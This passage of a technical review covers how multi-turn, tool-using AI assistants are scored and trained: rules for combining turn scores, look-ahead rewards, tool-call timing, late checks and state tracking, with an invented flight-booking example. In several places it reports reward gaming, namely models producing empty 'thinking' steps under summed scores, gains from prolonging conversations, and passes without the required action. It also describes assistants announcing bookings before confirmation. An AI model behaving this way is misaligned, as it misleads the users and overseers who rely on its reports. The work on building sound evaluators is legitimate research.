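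Shani and colleagues prove that a version of MTPO that tracks every state separately converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their neural version leaves out one stabilising term and lacks this guarantee, so they tested it on simulated lessons. One language model played a teacher, another played a student with particular learning habits, and Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences. They trained one teacher on comparisons of single replies, one on a Bradley–Terry score for whole conversations, and one with a variant of MTPO.

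With teachers of 3 billion parameters, Gemini Ultra rated the conversation-score teacher above the single-reply teacher in 82.0% of comparisons. It rated the MTPO teacher above the single-reply teacher in 95.1% and above the conversation-score teacher in 86.1%. At 770 million parameters, the figures were 54.8%, 72.3% and 71.2%, so scoring whole conversations instead of single replies helped the smaller teacher little by itself, and most of the gain came from the MTPO algorithm. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, and no people took part in either step. The paper mentions tool use as a possible application, with tool results as part of the state, but does not test it.

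### Combining turn scores

A rule f combines the turn scores into one number, and the choice of rule can change which of two conversations scores higher. The table applies five rules to two invented conversations. In the first, nine turns score 0.9 and one turn, which contains an irreversible error, scores 0. In the second, all ten turns score 0.8.

| Rule | Nine turns at 0.9, one at 0 | Ten turns at 0.8 | Right when |
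|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 | Requests are separate and a bad turn does no lasting harm |
| Sum | 8.1 | 8.0 | Every conversation has the same length and each turn adds its own value |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.80 | Turns depend on each other and one failure spoils the rest |
| Product | 0 | 0.11 | Each score is a chance of success and every step has to succeed |
| Average with a gate | 0 | 0.80 | A few known errors are fatal and the rest are matters of degree |

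Averaging the turn scores ranks the conversation with the irreversible error higher. The average also moves little when only a few turns change. When Gholami and colleagues added a second model to correct flagged messages from their simulated users, the average score of the dialogues rose by only 0.009. They did not treat this as evidence either way because most turns had stayed the same. An older study, *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), found that average turn ratings tracked outside readers' ratings of a dialogue reasonably well, but not the ratings of the users who had taken part.

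There is no agreed basis for weighting the turns. The 2021 study found that later turns had more effect on the overall rating, whereas *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) starts from evidence that early turns shape a user's impression. Its weighted score gives the first two turns 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the rest. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn therefore gets 0.10, so the score is a plain average. In a five-turn conversation, the first two turns get 0.10 each and the other three get about 0.27 each, although the evidence on early turns would suggest giving those turns more weight.

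If turn scores are added up, an assistant could gain by prolonging the conversation, since ten turns scored 0.5 total 5 and four perfect turns scored 1 total 4. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure in training on reasoning problems, where each step of a solution is scored. The model trained on summed scores learned to produce "thinking" steps without solving the problem. When the training rule was based on the minimum score instead, the update reduced the probability of the first wrong step the most.

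Several benchmarks use the minimum for dialogue as well. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) does so because one failed reply can compromise a closely connected conversation. *Soda-Eval* (2024) also found the minimum more representative than the average, but most of its dialogues then received a score of 2, so the scores do little to distinguish them. The minimum also doesn't rise when the assistant corrects a mistake. If the assistant books flight A by mistake and then exchanges it for B at no cost, the score is still 0 even though the traveller has the right ticket.

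The rule used to combine scores can greatly change published results. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) scored the same assistants on a test of instruction following, first using averages throughout and then using minimums throughout. Qwen3-Max fell from 81.73% to 47.50%, and GLM-5 from 52.63% to 7.13%. The ranking of the assistants stayed mostly the same, so the choice of rule may matter little to a developer who only wants to know which assistant is better, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a success rate.

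A gate avoids the worst faults of both the average and the minimum by setting the total to 0 for specified errors only. *AnthroDial* (2026), which tests how human-like a model seems in conversation, computes

S = v · (0.5 · S_turn + 0.5 · S_dialogue)

S_turn is the average over turns, S_dialogue is a separate score for the whole dialogue, and v is 1 for a valid case and 0 otherwise. The dialogue score is useful because no rule for combining turn scores can recover information missing from those scores, such as a contradiction between two replies that are each fine alone. *DynaEval* (2021) tried the mean, sum, maximum and product on turn-level metrics of the time, and none judged whole dialogues well. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) limits gates to core conclusions because, with gates everywhere, one miss would score the same as twenty.

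For the flight assistant, a sensible gate would be "the traveller ends up with a ticket for the wrong day". An evaluator with access to the airline's records can check this, and a mistake that the assistant repairs does not trigger the gate. Tone and clarity can go into the average.

### Scoring a reply by looking ahead

Reply scoring and conversation scoring can also be merged. The evaluator scores one reply, but the score is the average result of the conversations that could follow it:

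r_ahead(h_t, a_t) = E[ R(C) | h_t, a_t ]

In the example of the two Fridays, this gives the guess 0.4 and the question 0.9. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates this value by simulation. After each candidate reply, a user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for a limited number of turns, usually two. This is repeated three times, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score, R(C), is task success plus a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

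One of their cases closely resembles the invented example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code with unrequested steps, such as removing common words, and the other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. Scoring by immediate task success gives both replies 0, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the question.

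Training on this reward raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding tasks and from 11.0% to 16.5% on hard maths problems. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. On a separate test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 52.84% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.26%, but it also asked too often when the question was clear. The share of clear questions it answered without asking for clarification fell from 90.40% to 72.32%.

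Wu and colleagues criticise MTPO, the method of Shani and colleagues, as correlational, saying that it learns from scores attached to finished conversations rather than from the effect of each reply. That is fair for training on a fixed archive, but MTPO generates new conversations in every round and estimates the consequences of individual messages. Shani and colleagues also tested something close to a look-ahead reward. They continued the conversation from two candidate replies, compared the endings, and trained a reward model on the resulting labels. Flan-T5, a smaller judge, preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations to the one trained with this reward model in 59.2% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because training changes the assistant, while the labels describe what follows a reply under the old one. The online variants of Wu and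 colleagues' method can avoid this by running new simulations during training, but they require far more computation.

The other weak point is R(C) itself. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) kept the look-ahead formula, with a window of at most four turns, but added scores for justification, logical flow and novelty to the general ones in R(C), because they wanted an assistant for researchers. They used GPT-5-mini to score 8,620 synthetic conversations about scientific methods. They trained four models on this reward and, for comparison, on the general CollabLLM reward with the same data.

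For all four models, a language-model judge preferred the version trained with the scientific reward to the one trained with the general reward. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose two versions wrote replies of equal length, it did so 65.3% of the time. That model's score on GPQA-D, a set of expert-level science questions, rose from 22.56% before training to 31.65%. But the judge preferred the untrained version to the trained one for three of the four models, and rated the two about equal for the fourth. The untrained models wrote much longer replies, which language-model judges tend to favour, so these preferences may be weak evidence of quality.

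The losses on benchmarks are harder to dismiss. MINT, the benchmark closest to tool use in conversation, tests problem-solving over several turns with tools and feedback. The Llama model's success rate within five turns fell from 47.11% to 36.86% with the scientific reward and to 43.41% with the general one. A Qwen model of similar size rose from 66.07% to 69.63% with the scientific reward, so looking ahead does not always lower scores. An ablation suggests that the reward's length and format terms caused the Llama model's drop. When Gaddipati and colleagues removed them, the model scored 48.30% on MINT and its average response grew from 148 to 700 tokens. But its score on GPQA-D fell back to 23.06%, close to where it had started, so the pressure to be brief had helped on that benchmark.

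Simulating later turns would also be harder for an assistant that books flights. Wu and colleagues train on documents, programs and maths problems, where a simulated continuation changes nothing outside the conversation. A continuation in which the assistant books a flight needs a copy of the airline's records as they stood at the turn where the simulation begins. Without that copy, each simulated booking could make a real reservation.

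## Deciding when tools should be called

In the flight conversation, the assistant has to decide when to run each search and when to book, and the evaluator has to decide when to run each check. A badly timed booking can cost the traveller money, and the evaluator can read a tool's result correctly but still give the wrong score because it ran the check at the wrong time.

### Call, ask or answer

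At the start of a turn, the assistant can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or answer from what it already has. If the traveller moves the trip to 13 May, the assistant should search, because it already has the route and the budget. If the traveller says "next Friday", it should ask which date they mean. If they ask for the price in euros, it may be able to answer directly, provided the conversation already contains the fare and the exchange rate.

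Several projects turn these options into labels that an evaluator can score. *RealControlBench* (2026) has the assistant call a tool, ask for missing information, or abstain when no suitable tool exists. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) labels each of the assistant's outputs in a multi-turn conversation as a tool call, question, refusal or confirmation, and compares that label with the right action for the type of scenario. For example, the assistant should ask for a required argument that the designers withheld, and refuse if they removed the tool. Scoring this way takes little work, but the right action is set for a whole type of scenario, so it does not identify the turn at which the assistant should have asked.

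*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires annotators to use the entire trajectory when labelling a single turn, since earlier tool results often make a direct answer possible later on. It also forbids them from choosing "ask" as a cautious default. Training can make an assistant ask too often, as happened with CollabLLM's look-ahead reward, where the trained assistant asked for clarification even when the question was already clear.

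### Calling before the user has finished

A text assistant receives each message whole, but a voice assistant receives it word by word and may have enough information to call a tool before the speaker finishes. The time this saves matters to callers. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) compared three voice agents that negotiate freight rates in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds to the wait with every agent, more than any difference between the agents.

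*Heard Enough to Act* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the earliest actionable point as the first moment when the speech so far determines the tool and every required argument. In a fare search where the route is already known, this is when the traveller finishes saying the date. If t_fire is this moment and t_end is the end of the user's turn, a correct early call can save at most t_end − t_fire.

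No existing collection of spoken dialogue marked the earliest point at which a tool could be called, so the team built one with 26,694 synthetic dialogues, or 786 hours of audio, in 48 domains. Language models wrote the dialogues, a speech synthesiser read them out, and an alignment program timed each word. Another language model proposed the tool calls and when to make each one. Automatic checks then discarded calls that could not run, and repaired or delayed calls whose arguments the user had not yet given or later changed, which cut 140,595 proposals to 53,492. The median possible time saving was 1.36 seconds. Since the checks can only move a label later, the true earliest point may come before the labelled one.

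The team used these labels to train a 30-billion-parameter speech model that decides, after every 0.6 seconds of audio, whether to wait or call a tool. Its correct calls started an estimated 1.8 to 2.0 seconds earlier, on average, than those of a system that waits for the end of the turn. About half of these calls started no earlier, and a minority that started much earlier raised the average.

False starts are the bigger problem. Of 1,499 user turns in the test, 292 contained a request that was ready for a call. The more precise version of the model, which calls early, made calls in 418 turns, and 59% of those were unnecessary. Systems that waited for the end of the turn made calls in 751 to 789 turns, about two thirds of them unnecessarily. However, they missed only about a tenth of the turns that needed a call, while the early-calling model missed about four in ten.

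An evaluator could judge the timing of calls against t_fire, but that label can reflect words the assistant hadn't yet heard when it acted. Suppose the traveller says "the twelfth, no, sorry, the thirteenth". A label that accounts for the correction falls after it, so an assistant that searched at "twelfth" counts as too early, even though it had heard everything the search required. The size of the penalty should depend on the call, because searching for the wrong day only wastes a second, while booking it buys the wrong ticket.

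Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, build this difference into the system by sorting tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. Read-only calls run immediately, based on a guess about what the user wants. The assistant may also write a state-changing call early, but the system holds it until a commit point. This comes when the user's message is complete and the assistant has either started a new call or paused, which the system treats as a sign that the assistant has no more corrections to make. Until then, the assistant can overwrite or remove any call by its number. If a cancelled call has already run, the system cancels any calls that depended on it and discards its result if the assistant has not yet received it. Computer processors similarly delay each memory write until it is certain that the instruction will stand.

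The speedup came with a small loss of accuracy. With a cloud model from OpenAI, the average wait on a set of laptop-assistant tasks fell from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, and accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. On questions that need several searches, the wait fell from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds and accuracy from 71.6% to 71.0%. Two 3-billion-parameter models needed special training to work this way. They then ran 1.6 to 2.2 times faster than conventionally trained versions and lost 1.1 to 3.5 points of accuracy. All these tests used correct text delivered with speech-like timing, so they did not include misheard words.

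Mishearing could matter a good deal because the commit point depends on knowing when the user has finished and what the user meant. In some of the freight negotiations, Popoca Moran and colleagues played a recorded "ok" while the agent was still talking, as listeners do to show they are paying attention. The agent then registered an agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one system, 2 of 15 with another and none with the third. These counts are small, but an agent should wait for a clear yes before registering an agreement.

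### Results that arrive late

A slow tool creates the opposite problem. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives assistants two or three unrelated tasks at once and delays the result of each call by one or more rounds of exchange with the tools. The assistant should work on another task while it waits, but it must not take a step that depends on the missing result.

The team tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the benchmark's 712 combinations of tasks. The best, GPT-4.1, completed every task in 38.06% of combinations. Weaker models often made the next call before the previous result had arrived, sometimes with invented arguments. Longer delays did not hurt every model. With every delay set to two rounds, GPT-4.1 fell to 26.40%, but Qwen-Max rose from 25.56% to 30.76%.

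The tasks in AsyncTool are fixed at the start, and no user speaks during the delays. In a conversation, the user can change the request while a call is pending. If the traveller switches from 12 May to 13 May before the search for 12 May returns, the newest result will be flight A at $380, which is for the old date. An assistant that acts on the latest result would then book the wrong flight. Numbering the calls, as Hooper and colleagues do, at least lets the assistant match each result to its request.

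### What the evaluator needs in the record

To score timing, an evaluator needs to know when the assistant made each call, how much the user had said by then, when the result arrived, and which calls were pending or cancelled in between. In an invented spoken version of the flight conversation, the traveller says, "Make it the thirteenth instead, and book it if it's still under four hundred." The table gives times in seconds from the start of that message.

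| Time | Event | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | The traveller finishes the word "thirteenth" | The assistant can now search |
| 1.8 | The assistant sends the search | It searched 0.4 s after the earliest point and 2.2 s before the end of the message |
| 2.9 | The search returns flight B at $395 | The assistant can quote this fare from now on |
| 4.0 | The traveller finishes speaking | The assistant can now book |
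| 4.3 | The assistant sends the booking | It waited for the condition about the price |
| 4.8 | The assistant says that the trip is confirmed | The booking is still pending, so nothing supports the claim yet |
| 5.2 | The booking returns a confirmation | The claim turns out to be true |

Many logs omit timestamps and place each result directly after its call. In such a log, this turn looks correct because the confirmation appears to come before the announcement. If the airline had rejected the booking at 5.2 seconds, the evaluator would see that the announcement was false but could not tell whether the assistant had spoken too soon or ignored the rejection.

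Delay also has to be measured over the caller's whole wait. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the delays measured by two of their systems were 9% and 22% shorter than the caller's actual wait, because the systems started timing only after they detected the end of speech and stopped before their audio reached the caller.

Timing needs a separate score from correctness. Hooper and colleagues judge tasks by the final answer or state, because an exact comparison of tool calls would penalise an early guess that the assistant later corrected. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also check the final state, and require the correct calls to be among those the assistant made. Both rules allow for self-correction, but neither can detect that a booking was made two seconds too early if it happened to be right.

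### How often the evaluator should check

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 64 prompts per training step (one update of the assistant) and has it attempt each prompt 8 times, which makes 512 conversations per step. Each conversation has 10 turns, and the evaluator can make up to 3 tool calls per judgement, the same number as TIR-Judge's cap on programs. Checking after every turn takes up to 512 × 10 × 3 = 15,360 calls per step, while checking once at the end takes up to 512 × 3 = 1,536. At half a cent per call, 1,000 steps cost up to $76,800 with checks after every turn and up to $7,680 with one check at the end.

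The second schedule uses fewer calls only because it checks less. Three calls may be enough to look up the final ticket and one or two claims, but not to verify the fares, dates and policies from ten turns. Checking all of them at the end would take as many calls as the first schedule.

Cost matters more than delay here. A caller would notice an extra second, but the training procedure doesn't use the scores until the update, so the evaluator can check turn 4 while the assistant and the user simulator continue with turn 5.

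Caching avoids some tool calls. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark with a grader that searches the web, stores every search result under a key made from the query, the search settings and a date limit. The grader runs a new search only when it finds no matching entry. In the training example, if all eight attempts at each prompt quote the same fare in the first turn, they can share one set of three calls, which cuts the calls for that turn from 1,536 to 192. Every attempt is then checked against the same evidence, so a fare that changes between two checks cannot make one attempt look better than another. Caching avoids fewer calls in later turns, as the conversations diverge.

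This kind of cache key works for documents but is unsafe for a bookings database. A query for the traveller's reservations returns nothing before the assistant books a ticket, but returns the ticket afterwards. A cache that ignores the booking would give the evaluator the old, empty result. The key therefore also has to identify the conversation and the number of state-changing calls so far.

### Checking only some of the claims

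Another way to reduce tool calls is to search only when the evaluator is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on judges of short factual answers. The judge first gives a verdict from memory, with an uncertainty score based on the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts. If the score is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge reads three web results and tries again. If the new score is above a second threshold, it gives no verdict. The team used cases with known answers to set both thresholds so that the share of wrong verdicts among those given should stay below a chosen limit.

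With the error rate limited to 20% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a 14-billion-parameter judge settled 45% of cases without searching, and a 4-billion-parameter judge settled 9%. If these shares carried over to the training example, the 15,360 calls would fall to about 8,400 with the larger judge but only to about 14,000 with the smaller one. A 20% error rate is high for a training signal, but with a limit of 5%, the larger judge gave a verdict on only 21% of one assistant's answers, even with search available. Searching also left judges more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases.

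The statistical guarantee assumes that new cases are independent of each other and come from the same source as the ones used to set the thresholds. Neither assumption holds in this training setup, because turns in one conversation depend on each other and the assistant's answers change as it learns.

Models can also be poor judges of their own need for a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six tasks without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the model free to choose whether to call the tool. They define a model as needing the tool for a question if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. They define the tool's usefulness as the score with it minus the score without it, which can be negative. Need and usefulness are linked, because a tool can't improve an answer that is already perfect. The table gives four models'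 scores on a task that asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities, with web search as the tool.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share searched) | Best possible choice (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
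| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

The last column uses hindsight to keep whichever answer turned out better, so no real system could quite match it. GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the ideal but gained nothing, so it searched on the wrong questions. GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as it should have. Searching raised its factual accuracy to a higher band in 44% of cases where it needed help, but lowered the band in 32% of cases where its answer was already good.

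Wu, Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activations. For most models, the classifier predicted whether a search was needed better than the model's own statements did. Whether a search would help was much harder to predict, because a search can return poor results and the model can misuse good ones.

These models were answering questions, whereas an evaluator scores someone else's answers and so has the advantage of a specific claim to test. But an evaluator that searches only when in doubt may miss the errors that matter most, those that sound plausible. "Your trip on 13 May is confirmed" is equally plausible in the good and the flawed version of the conversation, so such an evaluator may not check it.

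A fixed rule is safer here. The evaluator could check every turn in which the assistant changes something or states a fact that its own tools did not return, and check the final state once. If two of the ten turns in each conversation meet that condition, each conversation gets three checks and a training step takes 4,608 calls, 30% of the number needed to check every turn.

### The late-check error

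Whichever schedule the developer chooses, the evaluator checks a claim some time after the assistant makes it, so a fare correctly reported as $395 can be marked false if it has since risen to $430. An assistant that guessed $430 without searching would pass. Training on such scores would push the assistant away from reporting what it found, perhaps towards vague answers such as "around $400" that a later search is less likely to contradict.

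Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how delaying judgment affects scores. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and a language-model judge that checks the assistant's claims against the live versions of the web pages the assistant cites. They judged the same finished work three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. In a separate test, judging one set of work repeatedly against fixed evidence changed the average by less than a point, so the judge's inconsistency can't explain the fall. When they ran three assistants afresh 30 days apart and judged each run promptly, scores did not decline systematically.

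Huang and colleagues treat the falling score as intended, because a recommendation based on an old price is less useful to someone acting on it now. That makes sense for a buyer's guide, but in training the score should depend on what the assistant could have known when it replied, which doesn't include a price change three weeks later.

Correct answers to questions about financial data can go out of date within a day. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 109 questions about share prices, interest rates and similar figures, and tested whether the correct answer from one day would still pass on the next. It failed on 66 questions after the first day and on 68 after the second. Most of the questions concern market prices, so these rates are near the upper end of what an evaluator would meet. Four of the first day's answers were wrong on the second day but right again on the third,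 so answers do not always become steadily less accurate with time. To score past runs, *LiveSearch* uses a dated copy of the correct answers instead of looking them up again.

Timing matters much less for stable facts. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later for 2,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets. The search engine returned largely different pages, but the share of wrong verdicts hardly changed and stayed within the limit. An evaluator can therefore check a country's capital at any time, while a fare may be out of date before the conversation ends. None of these studies scored conversations in which an assistant acts for a user, so the size of the error there is unknown.

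*ReLiveGym* (2026) is designed to avoid this error. In one task, an assistant reports the prices of three assets every hour for two weeks, and the benchmark compares each report with the market price at the moment of submission. In another, the assistant records companies' financial filings, and a record counts only if the assistant saved it after fetching that company's data. A correct guess, like the one of $430, therefore gets no credit.

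Both rules work because the benchmark replays stored data and controls the clock. On the open web, an evaluator can try to keep only evidence from before the claim, but much of the web has no reliable date. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) applied this filter to a collection of fact-checked claims, and only 45% of the 2,385 training claims kept any evidence. An archived copy shows that a page existed before the claim only if the copy was made before the claim.

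The evaluator may not need a new search to check the $395 fare. The trajectory already contains the observation "Flight B, $395", and if the observation has a timestamp, it shows that the assistant reported what it had just found. A new search could only test whether the fare tool was right, and a result of $430 an hour later cannot settle that, but a saved copy of the fares from the time of the observation could. If the record has neither the observation nor a saved copy, the evaluator should treat the fare as unverified rather than false, as Huang and colleagues do with claims whose cited page is inaccessible.

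## Recovering the state the evaluator must check

An evaluator can check a quoted fare with just a timestamped observation. A booking is harder to check because it has to match both what the traveller wants at the time of booking and what the airline has on file, and the trajectory may not show either directly.

### Three records of one conversation

The evaluator has to distinguish the current request, the environment state, and the assistant's view. The current request is everything the user has asked for, with later changes applied. The environment state here is the airline's reservations and fares. The assistant's view is the user's messages and the results of its own tool calls so far. Research on dialogue state tracking has long covered the current request, but *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* points out that it does not infer the contents of the database behind the tools.

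The table traces all three through the flight conversation. It assumes that the booking tool returns only the words "Booking confirmed".

| When | Current request | Airline's records | What the assistant has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | A flight on 12 May for under $400 | No reservation | Flight A, 12 May, $380 |
| After turn 2 | A flight on 13 May for under $400 | Good version: flight B, 13 May. Flawed version: flight A, 12 May | Also flight B, 13 May, $395, and "Booking confirmed" |
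| After turn 3 | The same flight, and its price in euros | No change | Also the exchange rate, 0.90 |
| At scoring | No change | Same reservation, but B now costs $430 | No change |

The two versions differ in a single cell, the airline's records after turn 2, which a transcript of the messages leaves out. The traveller can't see the wrong booking either, because in conversations of this kind only the party that makes a tool call sees the result (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, *A Matter of TASTE*, 2026).

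A third version shows why the assistant's view needs its own column. Suppose the assistant correctly requests flight B, but a fault in the airline's system records flight A and returns "Booking confirmed". The traveller again has the wrong ticket, and the airline's records match those in the flawed version. An evaluator that compares only the traveller's request with those records would blame the assistant for an error it had no reason to suspect.

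### Reading the logged calls

An evaluator that has only the trajectory can check which calls the assistant made. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, ran such checks on 500 scenarios based on workflows from about 350,000 real support calls. A rule-based checker looked for three faults in each log: a required tool that the assistant never called, a call to an unavailable tool from which it did not recover, and a conversation that never reached an end. Five language-model judges then graded the same conversations on criteria such as whether the assistant followed the company's procedure and whether it invented actions.

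For Ministral-8B, a small open model, the rules passed 86.8% of conversations and the judges passed 10.8% on average. For GPT-5.4, the best model tested, the figures were 90.6% and 45.0%. Part of the gap exists because the judges applied a stricter standard and could not pass a conversation that had failed the rules. Even so, calling the right tools is weak evidence of success. Both versions of the flight conversation contain two searches and a booking, so rules like these would pass both, but a judge could notice which flight the booking request names.

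Judges that read logs are not very consistent, though. Depending on the judge, 33.8% to 58.6% of GPT-5.4's conversations passed, and agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. All five judges still ranked GPT-5.4 first.

Agreement with people varies too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks, at about 11 minutes per run. On LiveMCPBench, where a language model grades the log, the official verdict differed from the experts' in 29 of 95 cases. That grader writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Over 23 complete reruns with the same assistant, the benchmark score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard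 deviation would be 4.7 points. The reruns repeated the assistant's work as well as the grading, so the grader causes only some of the variation.

### Comparing the final database with a target

τ-bench takes the judgement out of the main check. Each task comes with a starting database and a reference sequence of tool calls, and running those calls on the starting database produces the target state. When a conversation ends, the benchmark compares the actual database with the target:

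pass = 1 if s_T = s*, and 0 otherwise

Here s_T is the state at the end of the conversation and s* is the target. In the flight example, the reference sequence is a booking of B, so the target contains one reservation, for 13 May. The comparison ignores the steps taken to reach s_T, so an assistant that runs five searches before booking B still passes.

Exact comparison can also fail a conversation over details that don't matter, such as the timestamp on the airline booking. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its training environments by removing fields that vary between runs without affecting the task. It tests whether φ(s_T) = φ(s*), where φ removes those fields.

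*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits the database check with "unambiguous success criteria", and the check does agree with people more often than the LiveMCPBench grader does. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 112 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that the official verdict matched the experts' in 101. Of the other 11, eight were successful runs marked as failures and three were unsuccessful runs marked as passes. In one of those three, the user asked to return two orders, and the assistant handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the target was the unchanged database.

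Developers can screen out tasks with this weakness. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how assistants recover from errors, drops τ-bench tasks whose reference calls only read data, because an assistant's mistakes would not change the database. Yuan and colleagues regenerate any state-changing task whose target state already holds at the start. Neither filter suits a developer who wants to train an assistant to refuse a forbidden refund, because the correct final state is the same as the starting one. Such tasks also need a check on the messages.

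The check also doesn't cover how the assistant reached the final state or what it told the user along the way. τ-bench supports separate checks on actions and messages, but Keren and colleagues note that most tasks leave them out of the main reward. An assistant could still pass if it booked flight B but quoted the price of flight A (€342).

The larger obstacle is the work needed to build the database, the tools and the targets. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* cites AppWorld, a simulated world of phone apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

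### Inferring a substitute state from the log

The same paper, written at PayPal, proposes a method that needs fewer resources, called Proxy State-Based Evaluation. A language model, the state tracker, reads the log and writes down what the database would contain if there were one. The team wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management. Each specifies the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the starting state, the expected final state and the assistant's expected behaviour.

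After every tool call, the tracker computes

s̃ = f( everything in the trajectory so far )

where s̃ is the proxy state. It rereads the whole history each time, because updating the previous estimate would let errors build up. Language models also simulate the tools, and their results have to be consistent with the latest proxy state. At the end, a judge compares the final proxy state and the assistant's messages with the scenario. It then gives one of three verdicts: goal completed, failure caused by the user, or failure caused by the assistant.

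In the flawed flight conversation, the proxy state starts without a reservation and stays that way through both searches. The booking request is for flight A and the tool reports success, so the tracker adds a reservation for 12 May. The scenario requires one for 13 May, so the judge records a failure by the assistant.

Three people checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and, by majority vote, judged 92% correct. That accuracy is good for a single check but less so for scoring every turn, because if errors were independent, the tracker would get ten states in a row right in only 43% of conversations.

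The paper puts agreement between people and the judges at over 90%. Its appendix, which reports how often two experts and the judge all gave the same label on 50 conversations, has 94.7% for each of two checks on the simulators but only 82.7% for whether the assistant completed the goal, which is the label that matters most here. (None of these percentages is a whole number of conversations out of 50. They would fit an average over pairs of raters, in which case all three agreed on goal completion only 74% of the time.)

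The team tested three set-ups with different choices of models as simulators, tracker and judge. The five assistants kept the same ranking in all three, but their scores varied. GPT-5's success rate was 85.8% in the original set-up, 75.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 86.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role. Using GPT-4o as a weaker tracker raised the rate at which simulated tools invented information from 1.3% to 3.6%.

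A proxy state can only be as accurate as the results in the log. This matters little in the paper's simulations, because the simulated tools read from the proxy state and there is no separate database that could differ from it. It matters more with a real airline, whose system might record flight A after the assistant requests flight B. The tracker would then infer a reservation for B, and the evaluator would pass a conversation that left the traveller with the wrong ticket.

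### Letting the evaluator inspect the live environment

An evaluator that can open the airline's records would catch that fault. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an evaluator, VAGEN, for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. Screenshots often don't show the result of a task, such as a changed file or setting, so VAGEN can check it directly.

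VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check. A language model first condenses the agent's log into a list of what appeared on screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans. VAGEN reads this list with the final screenshot and gives a verdict if the result is clear. If it isn't, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. If the result is still unclear, it inspects the machine by running commands or Python code, or by operating the screen. For a task such as buying a book online, it can open the order page and look for the purchase.

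The main test used 361 desktop tasks and two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on UI-TARS, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of verdicts that matched human labels.

| Evaluator | Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads screenshots and the action history | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ProRe, an earlier evaluator that relies mainly on probing the machine | 87.3 | 88.4 |
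| VAGEN | 92.9 | 93.4 |

When VAGEN accepted a run by the weaker agent, it was wrong 11.5% of the time. Live access accounts for much of its lead. Without the tools for interacting with the machine, its accuracy against the benchmark's own test scripts fell by about five points on both agents' runs. Those tools also made checking slower, with about 17 steps per verdict on Claude's runs instead of six. Cui and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards to train UI-TARS, which raised its success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with ProRe.

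The paper also argues that these tasks are easier to verify than to solve, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of them as an agent but gave the right verdict in 83.1% of cases as an evaluator. This comparison makes the evaluator look better than it is, since a program that accepted every run would have been right 55.9% of the time.

VAGEN has not been tried on conversations. Each of its tasks begins with one instruction that never changes, so it doesn't have to work out the current request. It gives one verdict on the whole run and doesn't score individual steps. Because it inspects the environment as it is at the end of the run, it can make the late-check error.

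### Code, a model, or both

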